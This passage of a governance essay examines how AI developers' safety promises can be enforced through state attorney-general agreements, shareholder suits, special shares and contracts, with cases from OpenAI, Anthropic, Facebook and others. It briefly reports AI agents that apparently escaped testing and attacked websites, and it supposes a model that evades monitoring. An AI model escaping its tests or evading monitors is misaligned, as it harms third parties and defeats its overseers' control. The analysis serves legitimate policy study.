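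Critics think the states should have asked for much more. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent organisation. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) describes a precedent. After Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, it gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the coalition, saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in letting the same people serve on both boards.

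Obsolete objects that the outcome was political. By its account, the law allowed the restructuring only if OpenAI showed that the change would advance the mission, but the decision was up to two elected officials facing one of the country's most powerful companies.

The Blue Cross approach would have removed the conflict of interest, but a foundation that received only money and ordinary shares could not have halted an AI model. An independent board that also kept the Class N shares and the committee would have been better for safety, because the states secured those powers but left them mostly with people who also run the company.

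### The agreement's first year

The best evidence in the agreement's favour is Kolter's testimony under oath in 2026 that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said the committee's questions had also held up other releases, and he reported no resistance from the company. So the committee does use its power, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the delays were or how much they cost the company.

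The committee's role in the Hugging Face incident is less encouraging. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee. It also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had its own staff. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the committee would oversee the review of the incident.

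In May 2026 OpenAI also published a second safety framework, written to satisfy California's SB 53 and the EU's rules. Not For Private Gain points out that the new framework omits the older one's promise to stop development when a model reaches critical capabilities, and that it mostly covers models released to outsiders. OpenAI thus limited what California can enforce under SB 53, and the memorandum does not require OpenAI to restore the promise.

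*OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met the deadline for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. The appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition. California's text calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to serve only on that board, which may have meant that an existing nonprofit director should leave the company's board. Neither state seems to have insisted on that reading.

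The same website criticises a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras at the time. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that EyesOnOpenAI had asked Bonta to investigate the contract and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. His promise not to object depends on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts, so he could reopen the restructuring if it hid some.

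OpenAI's plan to list its shares has drawn more attention from the states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served the subpoena on behalf of 42 states on 12 June. The Economic Security Project published the coalition's request that Bonta have the nonprofit's assets valued independently before a listing. A listing would not by itself require notice under the memorandum unless it changed control of the company or reduced the rights of the Class N shares.

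Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that California opened an investigation in September, after the Hugging Face attack, and then served a subpoena. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reports that Delaware served its own subpoena a year after clearing the restructuring. The memorandum already entitled California to quarterly meetings with senior managers and "timely information" about operations. If the California Attorney General is right that OpenAI obstructed his subpoenas, these rights, which are weaker than a subpoena, were of little use.

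Bonta's November lawsuit names as defendants both the company and the nonprofit, which his own agreement relied on as a guardian. The title page of his complaint does not cite the memorandum. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that he wants an injunction and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the agents' roughly 17,600 hostile actions as a violation, each defendant would owe about $44 million, a sixth or so of the $280 million gain in the earlier example, though the injunction could matter far more.

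### Musk v. OpenAI and who may enforce a charity's promises

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and donated to it while it was a nonprofit. He later sued, claiming that OpenAI had deceived him by accepting his donations and then abandoning its mission.

Donors usually cannot enforce a charity's promises unless they reserved that right when they gave. Without this rule, every donor could challenge the directors' decisions in court, including donors with interests of their own, such as Musk, who owned a competitor. But Musk also had the money and motive to pursue a case that an attorney general might drop. According to Obsolete, the judge made clear that she could have blocked the restructuring if Musk had standing.

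In May 2026 a jury rejected Elon Musk's $150 billion suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), finding that he had waited too long to sue. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises, and an appeal would first have to overturn the finding on timing.

A private plaintiff with a weak claim to enforce a charity's promises can still force evidence to be made public. The trial produced Kolter's testimony about the committee's delays and many documents about directors' outside interests, none of which the memorandum had required OpenAI to publish.

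In California, the attorney general can authorise a private person, called a relator, to sue over a breach of charitable trust. But the relator needs his permission, so this does not help if he is unwilling to act.

### The orders against Facebook

The FTC's orders against Facebook, now Meta, had more force than OpenAI's memorandum, and they had to restrain a founder who controlled a majority of the shareholder votes.

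In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it or making it public. Facebook settled without paying a fine, and the resulting order became final in August 2012. The order barred Facebook from misleading users about privacy and required their express consent before it shared data more widely than their settings allowed. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and have an outside firm assess it every two years for 20 years.

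Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC as its assessor. While the order was in force, an app developer gave Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, data on as many as 87 million users. PwC nevertheless found Facebook's privacy controls effective in its report for the two years to February 2017. The public learned the scale of the problem in 2018 from journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee.

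In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion settlement with Facebook for breaches of the 2012 order. The penalty was by far the largest for privacy violations until then, and equalled about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue. Yet Facebook's shares rose when the amount leaked. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left Facebook's business model intact and shielded its executives.

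The new terms did address Mark Zuckerberg's control. Facebook had to create a privacy committee of independent directors whom he could not dismiss on his own. He had to certify the company's compliance every quarter and faced criminal penalties for a false certification. The FTC gained the right to approve and remove the outside assessor. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken this order too, citing gaps that the new assessor had found in its privacy programme. Meta disputed the allegation.

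The first order did not restrain Zuckerberg, but it made the later penalty possible, since the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It failed mainly at detecting violations. Facebook had chosen its own assessor, and seven years passed between the order and the fine. The second order seems to have improved detection, but Zuckerberg kept his votes and his job. OpenAI's memorandum lacks even the outside assessments that the first order required, and it leaves daily supervision to the nonprofit.

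### What a stronger agreement would contain

Eight terms would close most of these gaps:

1. The company signs as well as the nonprofit, and any buyer or successor must accept the same duties.
2. The nonprofit may not give up its controlling shares, replace the safety committee's members or reduce its powers without the attorney general's written consent. If he does not answer, the change cannot go ahead.
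3. Most of the nonprofit's directors, and every member of the safety committee, have no seat on the company's board and no financial interest in the company.
4. The committee has its own technical staff and a guaranteed budget, and must order a halt when a model fails a stated test. Its power covers training and internal use.
5. The company reports each loss of control to the attorney general within days, and his experts may inspect its records and systems.
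6. A court enters the terms as a judgment, with daily penalties linked to the company's revenue.
7. A court must approve any waiver, amendment or termination, after public notice.
8. If the attorney general does nothing within 60 days of a complaint, another named enforcer may ask the court to act.

The second term gives a state official a veto over a private company's structure, which the official could abuse by demanding jobs or political favours. The memorandum already combines safety commitments with a promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California. The consent requirement should therefore cover only changes that weaken safety oversight, and OpenAI should be able to appeal a refusal to a judge within weeks.

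After its restructuring, OpenAI had little reason to accept such terms, but Bonta's lawsuit gives California new leverage. A company preparing to sell shares to the public would rather not have a public nuisance case pending, and Bonta could insist that any settlement be entered as a court judgment.

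## Shareholder rights and special shares

Shareholders can act without an attorney general's permission, even if he ignores a company's breach of its promises. A single investor can exercise some shareholder rights, but others require a majority. The table shows which of these rights a founder who controls most of the votes can defeat.

| Right | Who holds it | Does founder control defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
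| To vote on directors and major changes | Holders of voting shares | Yes, except on matters reserved for another class |
| To put a proposal to a vote | Under federal rules, anyone who has held at least $2,000 of a listed company's shares for three years, or more for a shorter time | The founder cannot stop the vote but can win it |
| To inspect company records | In Delaware, any shareholder with a proper purpose | No, though the law limits which records |
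| To sue on the company's behalf | In Delaware, anyone who has held shares since the wrong occurred | Not directly, but directors can often block the suit |
| To sue over a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests | Shareholders with a large enough stake | No, unless the founder first ends the company's public benefit status |
| To veto a decision through a special share | Whoever holds the share | Only if the founder can cancel or amend the share |

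### Votes on AI at the largest companies

Shareholder proposals are usually not binding, so a board may ignore one even if a majority supports it. Proposals on AI have not come close to a majority. In 2025, Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal for a yearly report about the risks of improper data use in AI. *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, from the database of the investor network PRI, puts support at 12.37%. A proposal for an independent study of how Alphabet's AI-driven advertising affects human rights won 14.29%, according to PRI. Alphabet's founders hold just over half the votes. If they cast all of them against both proposals, support among the other shareholders was roughly 25% and 29%.

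Alphabet's June 2026 ballot included proposals on board oversight of AI, AI-generated misinformation and AI data use, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc*. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) reports that all ten shareholder proposals failed. One would have given every share one vote. It failed because of the ten-vote shares, most of which belong to the founders. It won 31% of the total vote, but an estimated 96% without those shares. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that most independent shareholders at Meta also wanted equal votes and lost for the same reason.

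Founder control explains why these proposals failed, but not why the 2025 proposals on AI received so much less support than equal voting. Outside shareholders overwhelmingly wanted more voting power, but most did not want to use it to seek reports on AI.

No founder holds a majority of the votes at Microsoft or Amazon. In December 2024, about 36% of votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for a report on how the company obtains data for training AI. Earlier that year, about 10% of votes at Amazon supported a proposal for a new board committee on AI. Neither proposal would have restricted a dangerous model, so the results are only indirect evidence of how shareholders would vote on a proposal that would.

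Getting a proposal onto the ballot has also become harder. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, used to advise on whether a company could leave a proposal out. In November 2025 it said it would stop doing so in most cases through September 2026. A company only had to declare that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out, and a shareholder who disagreed had to go to court.

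### Whether shareholders want restraint

Large pension and index funds are the shareholders most likely to be cautious. They are "universal owners", which own a slice of nearly every listed company and so bear much of the harm that one company does to the others.

The developer in the earlier example gains $280 million by skipping a safety test. If skipping it creates a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that destroys $1 trillion of value in other companies, the expected loss is $1 billion. A fund that owns 5% of every company, including the developer, gains $14 million and expects to lose $50 million, so it should want the test. It should object to skipping the test whenever the chance of such an accident exceeds about one in 3,600. An investor who owns 5% of the developer and nothing else also gains $14 million, but loses only if the accident hurts the developer too.

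The argument is sound, but it depends on what the fund's managers believe. A universal owner also holds large stakes in AI companies and in the businesses that expect to profit from their products. If its managers think faster AI development will raise the value of the whole portfolio, diversification gives them a reason to favor it. They also cannot easily check the odds of an accident. An index fund's very low fees leave little money for research on AI risk, and its competitors would benefit from any research it paid for without sharing the cost.

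Delaware law also limits what shareholders can demand of directors. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider the harm it does to its shareholders' other investments. The court dismissed the case, holding that directors of an ordinary company must pursue that company's value. A universal owner may therefore vote for restraint, but it cannot require an ordinary company's board to protect the owner's other investments.

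Investors with a large stake in one developer have a stronger reason to want growth. Tallarita counts Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital among the investors whose pressure helped defeat OpenAI's board in 2023. But Amazon warned the government about Anthropic's models in June 2026 despite its stake in the company, and Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed its next training run. Still, it would be unwise to rely on a majority of shareholders to choose safety when it is expensive. Rights that a small minority can use alone are more promising, because one determined investor is enough to exercise them.

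### Suing over the balance of interests

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* allows shareholders to sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance profit with the company's public benefit and the interests of people it affects. To sue, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026), so about 24,100 of them would have been enough. OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders need the full 2%, which was worth about $10 billion at the time of its restructuring. If OpenAI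 goes public, the $2 million threshold will apply, making its directors much easier to sue.

A safety charity might well raise $2 million for the shares, but it would probably lose the case. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and free of conflicts of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Suppose Anthropic's directors read that a model has failed a safety test, hear that a rival is about to release a similar one, and decide that humanity is safer with Anthropic in the lead. A sensible person could agree with them, so the court would not consider whether they were right. The charity would have a stronger case if it could prove that the directors never looked at the test result.

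The charity also could not rely on a director's large holding of Anthropic stock, because under the code, owning shares does not by itself create a conflict over the balance of interests. Without a conflict, a failure to balance those interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, so directors would rarely have to pay damages. Anthropic or OpenAI could remove this last protection by stating in its charter that a failure to balance is a breach of loyalty, which would put directors' own money at risk.

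Members of the public cannot sue, because directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit or on the harm the company does to them. If directors did owe them such a duty, anyone could sue a company with Anthropic's purpose.

The public benefit form therefore protects cautious directors better than it stops reckless ones. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), for example, Stavros Gadinis of UC Berkeley School of Law says Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had distrusted him. The board of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests against the price.

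Tallarita wants AI companies to give outsiders the power to enforce the mission and strong incentives to use it. Anthropic may already have the means to do this, because it has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, ABC News reports. That stake would far exceed the threshold for a shareholder lawsuit. If people independent of the company ran the fund and had a duty to challenge serious breaches of the mission, Anthropic would face a plaintiff that could afford to lose some of its profits.

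### Directors who ignore a warning

Shareholders can also sue on the company's behalf over directors' failure to supervise it, without needing a 2% stake. These suits are named after *Caremark* (1996), in which a Delaware judge called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Plaintiffs must prove that the directors either made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or had one and consciously ignored its warnings. In either case, the directors must have known they were neglecting their duty, so carelessness is not enough.

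The plaintiffs normally also have to show that at least half of the board could not judge the claim impartially. Otherwise the board decides whether the company sues. Independent directors, who usually make a company safer, can therefore make it harder to bring a case against its founders.

Two cases show how shareholder suits against directors over safety can succeed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), contaminated products from the ice cream maker Blue Bell had killed three people. The company's board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to the company. In 2021 a judge allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors over two crashes of the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and, after the first crash,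 treated the matter largely as a public relations problem. Insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle the case.

An ignored warning about an AI model could meet the same test, but only in narrow circumstances. Plaintiffs should easily be able to show that safety is central to the business. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Frontier developers also have systems for reporting risks, partly because SB 53 requires them, so plaintiffs would mostly have to prove that the board ignored a warning.

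Suppose a safety team tells the board that a model can evade monitoring, and the directors never discuss it. The model then attacks other companies' systems, and its developer loses billions in compensation and sales. This resembles the Boeing case, and the directors would have good reason to settle. If they had instead spent an hour on the warning, recorded their reasons and approved the release, a court would probably treat the decision as a business judgement that turned out badly. Shareholders would have a stronger claim if the directors had knowingly let the company break a law, such as SB 53, which requires it to follow its own safety framework.

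Shareholders can recover a loss only after the company has suffered it, so even a strong claim comes too late to stop a release. The threat of a lawsuit may still encourage boards to ask for and read test results. But directors have less to fear if their insurers will pay. Boeing's settlement was also smaller than the $280 million gain in the earlier example.

### What shareholders can read

The shareholders who sued the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing first used their right to inspect company records. They could hardly have shown what the directors knew without those records.

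Delaware narrowed this right in Senate Bill 21, which its governor signed on 25 March 2025 (Potter Anderson, *2025 Year in Review*). A shareholder must now describe the purpose of the inspection in reasonable detail and normally gets only formal documents, such as minutes and the papers that directors received. The shareholder can generally get emails and chat messages only if the formal records do not exist or the shareholder proves a compelling need for more. Researchers at an AI company may well warn of dangers in those messages, and if executives kept the warnings from the board, the minutes would not mention them.

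Shareholders' remaining rights to see company records could still be useful. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told OpenAI's safety committee about the suspicious activity before the Hugging Face attack. A shareholder with credible evidence of wrongdoing could demand the papers that the company's board received at the time. The committee's own minutes are harder to obtain, because the committee belongs to the nonprofit, which has no shareholders.

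Senate Bill 21 also made it harder to challenge deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. In most such deals, approval by either a committee of independent directors or the other shareholders is now enough to protect the controller. This could help a founder who wanted to move a developer's models into another company he controlled. Shareholders challenged this part of the law as unconstitutional, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* (2026).

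### Leaving for Nevada or Texas

A company can also leave Delaware. Musk moved SpaceX to Texas in February 2024, shortly after a Delaware judge cancelled his pay package at Tesla. Texas has since let listed companies restrict their shareholders much further, and SpaceX's *S-1/A*, filed before its listing, describes how far it went:

- Shareholders need 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price, to sue on the company's behalf.
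- To make a proposal, they need 3% of the voting shares for six months and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes.
- They may not bring class actions or have a jury, and some disputes go to private arbitration.
- To win against a director, they must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

SpaceX set a stricter requirement for shareholder proposals than it had to. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1057* allows a company to accept proposals from shareholders who hold either $1 million of its shares or 3% of them, but SpaceX's filing gives only the 3% option. Fortune (2026) concluded that probably only Musk would own enough shares to sue on the company's behalf. SpaceX was also the first major company to go public under an SEC policy permitting mandatory arbitration with shareholders, according to Consumer Finance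 Monitor (2026).

A federal court has already upheld a similar threshold for lawsuits at another Texas company. A threshold of $53 billion excludes good suits along with bad ones, though defenders of the Texas rules can reasonably say that many shareholder suits enrich lawyers more than shareholders. Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) calls the focus on shareholder protection fair but incomplete. Sen, Kerber and McGee of Reuters write that no one but Musk can fire him.

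xAI, now part of SpaceX, had once promised more. Musk founded it in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported that this status required a yearly outside assessment and a public report. xAI gave up the status in 2024, and the public did not learn of this until the following year. A promise that a company can drop without telling anyone does not bind its founder.

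Until 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation generally needed the votes of two-thirds of its shares to give up that status. Now a majority is enough unless its charter requires more. Anthropic's founders have a majority if they vote together, but the directors must first propose the change, and the trust elects most of the directors. Some shareholders have urged Anthropic and OpenAI to remain in Delaware (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026)). Anthropic did so when it listed. These protections would be much more durable if a company's charter required an independent body to approve any move to another state or change of status.

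### The US government's share in US Steel

A special share can give that power of consent to someone who does not depend on the company's profits. The US government obtained such a share in June 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel for about $14.9 billion. The government's single share pays no dividends, but without official consent US Steel may not:

- reduce or delay the investments that Nippon Steel promised
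- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate outside the United States
- transfer jobs or production abroad
- close certain plants before agreed dates

The president can also appoint a director. Under the charter, Donald Trump or his designee holds the power of consent while he is in office, and the Treasury and Commerce departments hold it afterward.

The government had leverage because a president can block a foreign takeover that threatens national security, and the two steel companies accepted the share in return for approval. Officials have no such leverage over an American developer that raises money from American investors. To get a special share, they would need the company's agreement, a foreign deal that required approval, or a new statute. A state attorney general could also ask for one in a settlement, as California's could when negotiating with OpenAI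 over his lawsuit.

The share soon proved effective. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers. The Commerce Secretary told the company that the president would not allow this, and US Steel reversed its decision within days. The government did not need a court to intervene, but this also meant that officials did not have to justify blocking the plan to a judge. A president could use the same power to reward a region that votes for him.

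A government veto over share sales would be more dangerous in an AI company. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If officials had held a special share with a veto over Anthropic's share sales, they could have demanded that it lift those restrictions in return for letting it raise money, and so weakened the safety that the share was meant to protect.

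A holder may also give up its veto. The British government kept a special share when it privatised the carmaker Jaguar, but gave it up in 1989, more than a year early, so that Ford could buy the company. Independent holders have done the same. Trustees hold a special share in the news agency Reuters to protect its independence, and its rules barred anyone from owning 15% or more. In 2008 the trustees waived that limit to let the Thomson family take control.

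### A special share for safety

An independent body would be a safer holder of a special share than a president, particularly if several institutions each appointed some of its members. Its vetoes should cover only decisions that affect safety, such as weakening the safety framework, giving up public benefit status, moving to another state or transferring the most capable models. It should have no say over jobs, headquarters or the political views a model expresses. It would have to publish its reasons for every veto and waiver, and a second body should have to approve each waiver. The company should be able to appeal to a judge within weeks, since a hostile or incompetent holder could otherwise badly damage it.

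The voting rights of a special share need careful wording because Delaware courts read such rights narrowly. In 1989 a judge held that a class's right to vote on harmful charter amendments did not cover a merger that had the same effect. Lawyers now often add "by merger, consolidation or otherwise" to these clauses. A special share in an AI developer would also need to cover subsidiaries and licences, because executives could otherwise use them to move the models without amending the charter.

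With that wording, investors would find it very hard to win a challenge, because no number of ordinary shares could override the veto. The company's leaders could avoid the veto more easily, by continuing to use a dangerous model internally without making any decision that needed consent. The charter should therefore also require consent for continued use after a failed safety test, and a verifier would have to report the failure directly to the special share's holder. Even then, the company's staff could leave together for a competitor, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, because a special share binds only the company that issued it.

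## Contracts with suppliers, customers and investors

Unlike a special share, a contract can also bind the companies a developer depends on. Because the company itself is the party to a contract, it stays bound when its directors or owners change. But the parties can agree to change or end the contract at any time, and usually only they can enforce it.

An outsider can enforce a contract only as a third-party beneficiary, someone the parties intended to benefit. People who would merely happen to be safer if a developer kept its word do not qualify. But the parties can name a beneficiary and require its consent to any change in the promise, and American courts generally respect both terms. Without the consent requirement, the parties can usually cancel the beneficiary's right until the beneficiary has relied on the promise or sued.

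### Promises, conditions and remedies

A covenant is a promise to do or not do something while the contract lasts. If a developer breaks a covenant not to release a model that has failed a safety test, the other party normally has to sue.

A condition is an event that must happen before a party has to perform. For example, an investor could agree to pay in five instalments, each due only if the developer has a current favourable report from an independent verifier. After a bad report, the investor would not owe the next instalment. Investors already use conditions for their own purposes. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank planned to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

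Loan agreements list events of default, which let the lender demand early repayment.

For a breach of contract, courts usually award damages equal to the other party's loss. A cloud company loses nothing when its customer skips a safety test, so it would win very little. American courts also refuse to enforce an agreed penalty far above the loss the parties could reasonably expect, so the $1.4 billion needed to deter the skipped test in the earlier example would probably be unenforceable. Putting the money in escrow, where a neutral agent holds it and pays it out when a stated event occurs, makes it easier to collect but doesn't make an excessive penalty enforceable.

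Specific performance, a court order to do what the contract promised, avoids having to put a price on the breach. In April 2022 Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. Share prices then fell, and in July he announced that he was ending the deal. The contract set a $1 billion fee for certain failures to complete the purchase. With Twitter's shares at about $33, paying that fee instead would have saved him more than $10 billion. But the contract also let Twitter seek specific performance if the banks' loans were available. Twitter sued in Delaware four days after his announcement, and the judge set a trial for October. Two weeks before the trial was due to start, Musk offered to pay the original price, and he bought the company on 27 October.

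Musk went through with buying Twitter before any judge ruled, so the threat of a court order was enough to move a very rich and very unwilling buyer. His promise was easy to enforce because he only had to pay a fixed sum. A judge would be much less willing to order a developer to "test its models responsibly" and then supervise the testing for years. A safety covenant should therefore forbid something specific, such as using a named model before it passes a named test.

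Twitter's board also wanted Musk to pay. When a shareholder sued to make him complete the purchase, the same court held that the contract gave shareholders no such right. If the board had settled for a small sum, shareholders could not have revived the deal.

### Who would enforce a safety clause

| Counterparty | Can it see a breach? | Can it bear the cost of enforcing? | Does it want to? |
|---|---|---|---|
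| Cloud company | It sees how much computing the developer uses, but rarely what for | Yes, though it loses sales | Rarely, especially if it owns part of the developer |
| Chip maker | Hardly anything after delivery | Yes | Rarely |
| Large business customer | Only faults in the product it buys | Yes, if it can switch to another model | For its own reliability and privacy, less for other people's safety |
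| Government as buyer | Yes, if the contract gives it access | Yes | It depends on who is in office |
| Lender | Whatever the developer must report | Yes | If a disaster would prevent repayment |
| Investor with a contract | Whatever the contract entitles it to see | Only a large one | Only if it will give up some returns |
| Rival developer | It can often interpret signs that others miss | Yes | Yes, partly to hurt a competitor |

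A cloud company has the fastest remedy, because it can switch off a customer's computing without going to court. But in October 2025 Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI, which had just agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, as Fortune reported. If Microsoft cut off OpenAI, it would lose sales and reduce the value of its own stake. Amazon and Google have the same conflict of interest with Anthropic. Asking a cloud company to act on someone else's report of a breach would be more realistic than asking it to look for breaches itself.

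Lenders have more reason for caution than shareholders do, since they earn the same interest however well the company performs. A lender owed $10 billion gets none of the $280 million in the earlier example. If skipping the safety test creates a one in 1,000 chance that the developer goes bankrupt and repays nothing, the lender loses $10 million on average, so it should want the loan agreement to require the test. However, lenders often waive a breach for a fee, and they do not worry about disasters that hurt only other people.

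Employees can help the government enforce its contracts with developers. If a federal contract required a developer to follow its own safety framework, and the developer knowingly hid a serious breach to get paid, the False Claims Act could make it pay three times the government's loss. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. But the Justice Department can almost always have the case dismissed, so these suits work poorly when the administration favours the developer.

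### Rivals that agree to slow down

Rival developers understand one another's work best, but competition law limits what they can promise each other. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so competitors who agree to delay better products risk breaking it. Executives can go to prison for the clearest violations, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

Good intentions are a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from bidding competitively because it said low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. An AI company would face the same difficulty if it defended an agreement to limit competition by arguing that racing is unsafe.

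Developers can agree on common tests or share warnings about dangerous behaviour with less risk under competition law if each decides alone when to release a model. They may also lobby together for a law that slows them all. An agreement to slow development would need official protection from competition claims. Under the Defense Production Act, the US president can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, which gives the companies a defence against such claims. The attorney general must first find that no less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Officials used this power for medical supplies in the COVID-19 pandemic, but it is uncertain whether slower AI development would qualify. A specific exemption from Congress would give firmer protection.

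A promise that one developer makes alone avoids this problem but gives nobody else a right to enforce it. OpenAI has promised in its Charter since 2018 that it would stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, but no rival could sue OpenAI for breaking that promise.

### The ethics board that Google promised DeepMind

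Google promised an ethics board in 2014 but never published the names of its members. In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that a written agreement would give the board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built.

DeepMind's founders also spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, like those nonprofits use. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks the month before. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

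The agreement's main flaw was that Google controlled both sides of it after the sale, because it owned DeepMind and employed the founders who might have complained. The founders' bargaining position was strongest before the sale, when they could have named the board's members in the contract, made those members third-party beneficiaries with money for lawyers, and refused to complete the sale until the board existed. Afterwards they could threaten to resign, but apparently that was not enough.

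### OpenAI, Microsoft and artificial general intelligence

A better-known safeguard, in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Microsoft's licence. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The exclusion in principle let OpenAI's nonprofit board withhold the most powerful technology from an investor.

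| Date | What the contract provided |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when OpenAI had built it |
| 2023 | The exclusion remained, but the companies reportedly tied AGI to a system able to earn about $100 billion in profit |
| October 2025 | An independent expert panel had to verify AGI. Microsoft kept OpenAI's models through 2032 even after AGI, and its research methods until verification or 2030, whichever came first |
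| April 2026 | The AGI clause disappeared. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive |

The expert panel was probably the best version of the test, because neither company could decide it alone. But by then the result mattered much less, since Microsoft would keep the models either way. Six months later the companies dropped the clause, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". In return for its concessions, OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud company.

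Both companies gained something and neither broke the contract. The public, which the exclusion was meant to protect, had no right to object. California's attorney general had no veto either, because OpenAI's memorandum with him does not require it to announce such an amendment. If the 2019 contract had made the nonprofit a separate party whose consent was necessary, its board would at least have had to approve each change openly. The board might well have agreed anyway, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computing power.

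Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in November 2023 was credible partly because they could have continued their work with technology that Microsoft already had a licence to use. A licence could be written to lapse if the investor hired a large part of the developer's staff soon after the board made a safety decision. Employees would still be free to leave, but the investor would gain much less by hiring them.

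### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was over limits that a developer had placed on its customer. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these terms as "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor block a forbidden use.

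Even asking about compliance was risky for Anthropic. One of its executives questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and the department later cited the questioning as a reason for distrust, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

In the autumn of 2025 the department began demanding a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He threatened to label it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally applied the label. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic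 Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received it before. Because Hegseth relied on two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

The courts disagreed, partly because the statutes differ:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but that the department could choose any supplier it liked.
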